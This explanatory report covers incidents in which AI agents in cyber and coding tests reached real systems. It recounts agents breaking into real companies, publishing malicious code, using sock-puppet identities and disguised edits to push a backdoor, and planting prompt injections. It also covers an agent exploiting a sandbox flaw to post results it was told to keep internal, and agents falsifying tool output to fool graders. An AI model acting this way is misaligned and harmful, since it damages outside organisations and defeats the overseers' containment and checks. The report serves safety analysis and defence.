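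| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and took credentials | Recognised that the systems were real in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious library on PyPI | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

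Opus 4.7 also gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

The Mythos 5 case began with fictional setup instructions that named a Python library nobody had published. The model published malicious code under that name. The library was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new libraries, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems.

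Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the library on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then treated unfamiliar security certificates and the year 2026 as evidence that it was in a simulation, and never reconsidered. Anthropic says the model's conduct fell short of what the company wants, regardless of what the model believed.

By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It says it will monitor tests continuously and check outside suppliers' environments more rigorously. Testing whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet would have been an easy precaution.

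### AISI's 122 runs

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. A virtual machine separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out of it.

AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

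In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to people and left instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools, a form of prompt injection.

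The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The fourth premise of the argument for bounding held because the maintainer, an outsider, checked the code after it had left the boundary. AISI had no control over that check, and it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempt from succeeding.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of scope, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The out-of-scope actions are hard to treat as separate events, because most came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The difference between the models could therefore depend heavily on what one agent did first.

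AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use. It had assumed that trained models would not need such instructions. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison, AISI described the extent to which the model recognised it was acting against real people as "uncertain".

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute is now adding live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable as intended, and the detailed network limits it already used in its other tests.

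AISI and a second independent tester both found such behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers both disclosures and reports that some of the attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

### A result posted to GitHub

The fourth case is the closest to ordinary coding, because the task did not involve hacking. During limited internal use, OpenAI asked a model designed for long tasks to improve NanoGPT, a public project for training a small language model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of what happened next.

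OpenAI had instructed a model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the project asked contributors to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. When the model found an improvement, it followed the project's instructions. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent about an hour finding a flaw in it, then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that step.

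The direct harm was small, but both an instruction and an enforced limit failed. Nobody had attacked the agent. It had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that required getting around a restriction. If there had been no flaw for it to find, the same choice would have been harmless, as it was with earlier models.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access after failures like this one that its earlier tests had missed. The company then built new tests, began monitoring whole sessions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. According to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better.

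### Faulty set-ups or agents that ignored limits?

One reading of these cases is that people configured the tests badly. Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the model's conduct. The other reading is that capable agents will pursue a task past limits they have recognised. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a genie granting a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

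| Case | Fault in the set-up | Evidence that agents recognised a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Flaws in the proxy, impossible tasks, missed warnings | Agents described the attack as outside the task |
| Anthropic's tests | An open connection and a false prompt | Opus 4.7 recognised real systems and continued |
| AISI's tests | No live monitoring, and misleading prompts in some runs | Mixed, although one agent disguised its activity |
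| GitHub posting | A flaw in the sandbox and conflicting instructions | The model spent an hour getting around a block |

Fixing the faults in the middle column would have prevented much of the harm. The agents also do not seem to have set out to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Faulty set-ups explain how the agents reached outside systems better than why they continued. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." AISI similarly found that misleading prompts did not fully account for its agents' behaviour, because some went out of scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve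 the task properly.

Some agents held back. One refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the message board whether it could email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. But over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person but did not do so.

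The evidence on whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended is limited. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of this, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators caught it making mistakes.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also falsified tool output in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small, obvious tests meant to help fool the grader. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

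Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over to channels it had not approved.

OpenAI's review of its training runs suggests that the two readings are connected. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. Probing beyond the intended bounds became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. A faulty exercise can therefore leave a gap and also train a model to look for gaps elsewhere.

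This is OpenAI's own explanation, and the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine such causes, including whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs, and to check whether a developer's remedies address it.

The evidence suggests that some agents knowingly exceeded their limits, most clearly in the Hugging Face breach and the Opus 4.7 runs. It doesn't establish that they had harmful aims of their own. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

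The dispute has limited bearing on how to design a sandbox. An agent that persistently searches for configuration errors makes them much more dangerous, but its persistence does little harm if the limits hold. AISI concludes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### Why these cases give no rate for ordinary coding

The frequencies in these reports depend greatly on the test. Anthropic's six cases amount to about one in 23,500 runs, while AISI's ten amount to one in 12. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of cyber test, and the company does not report how many runs had an open internet connection. AISI's total covers two difficult exercises with the internet available throughout.

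The three sets of hacking tests also ran without some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's agents also lacked the usual system prompt and Auto-review, though Anthropic's models kept their safety training.

These differences probably matter a lot. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the standard Codex harness and prompt, and agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. Both results come from the developer, and a drop relative to a hacking test does not show how often agents compromise outside systems in everyday work.

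Ordinary coding seldom gives an agent a reason to attack another company, but it often involves missing files, blocked downloads and tasks that can't be completed as described. The earliest incidents at OpenAI began with such obstacles. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents as a training task, but its environment blocked internet access. The agent tried to reach the documents through the package proxy and failed, but other agents succeeded eighteen days later.
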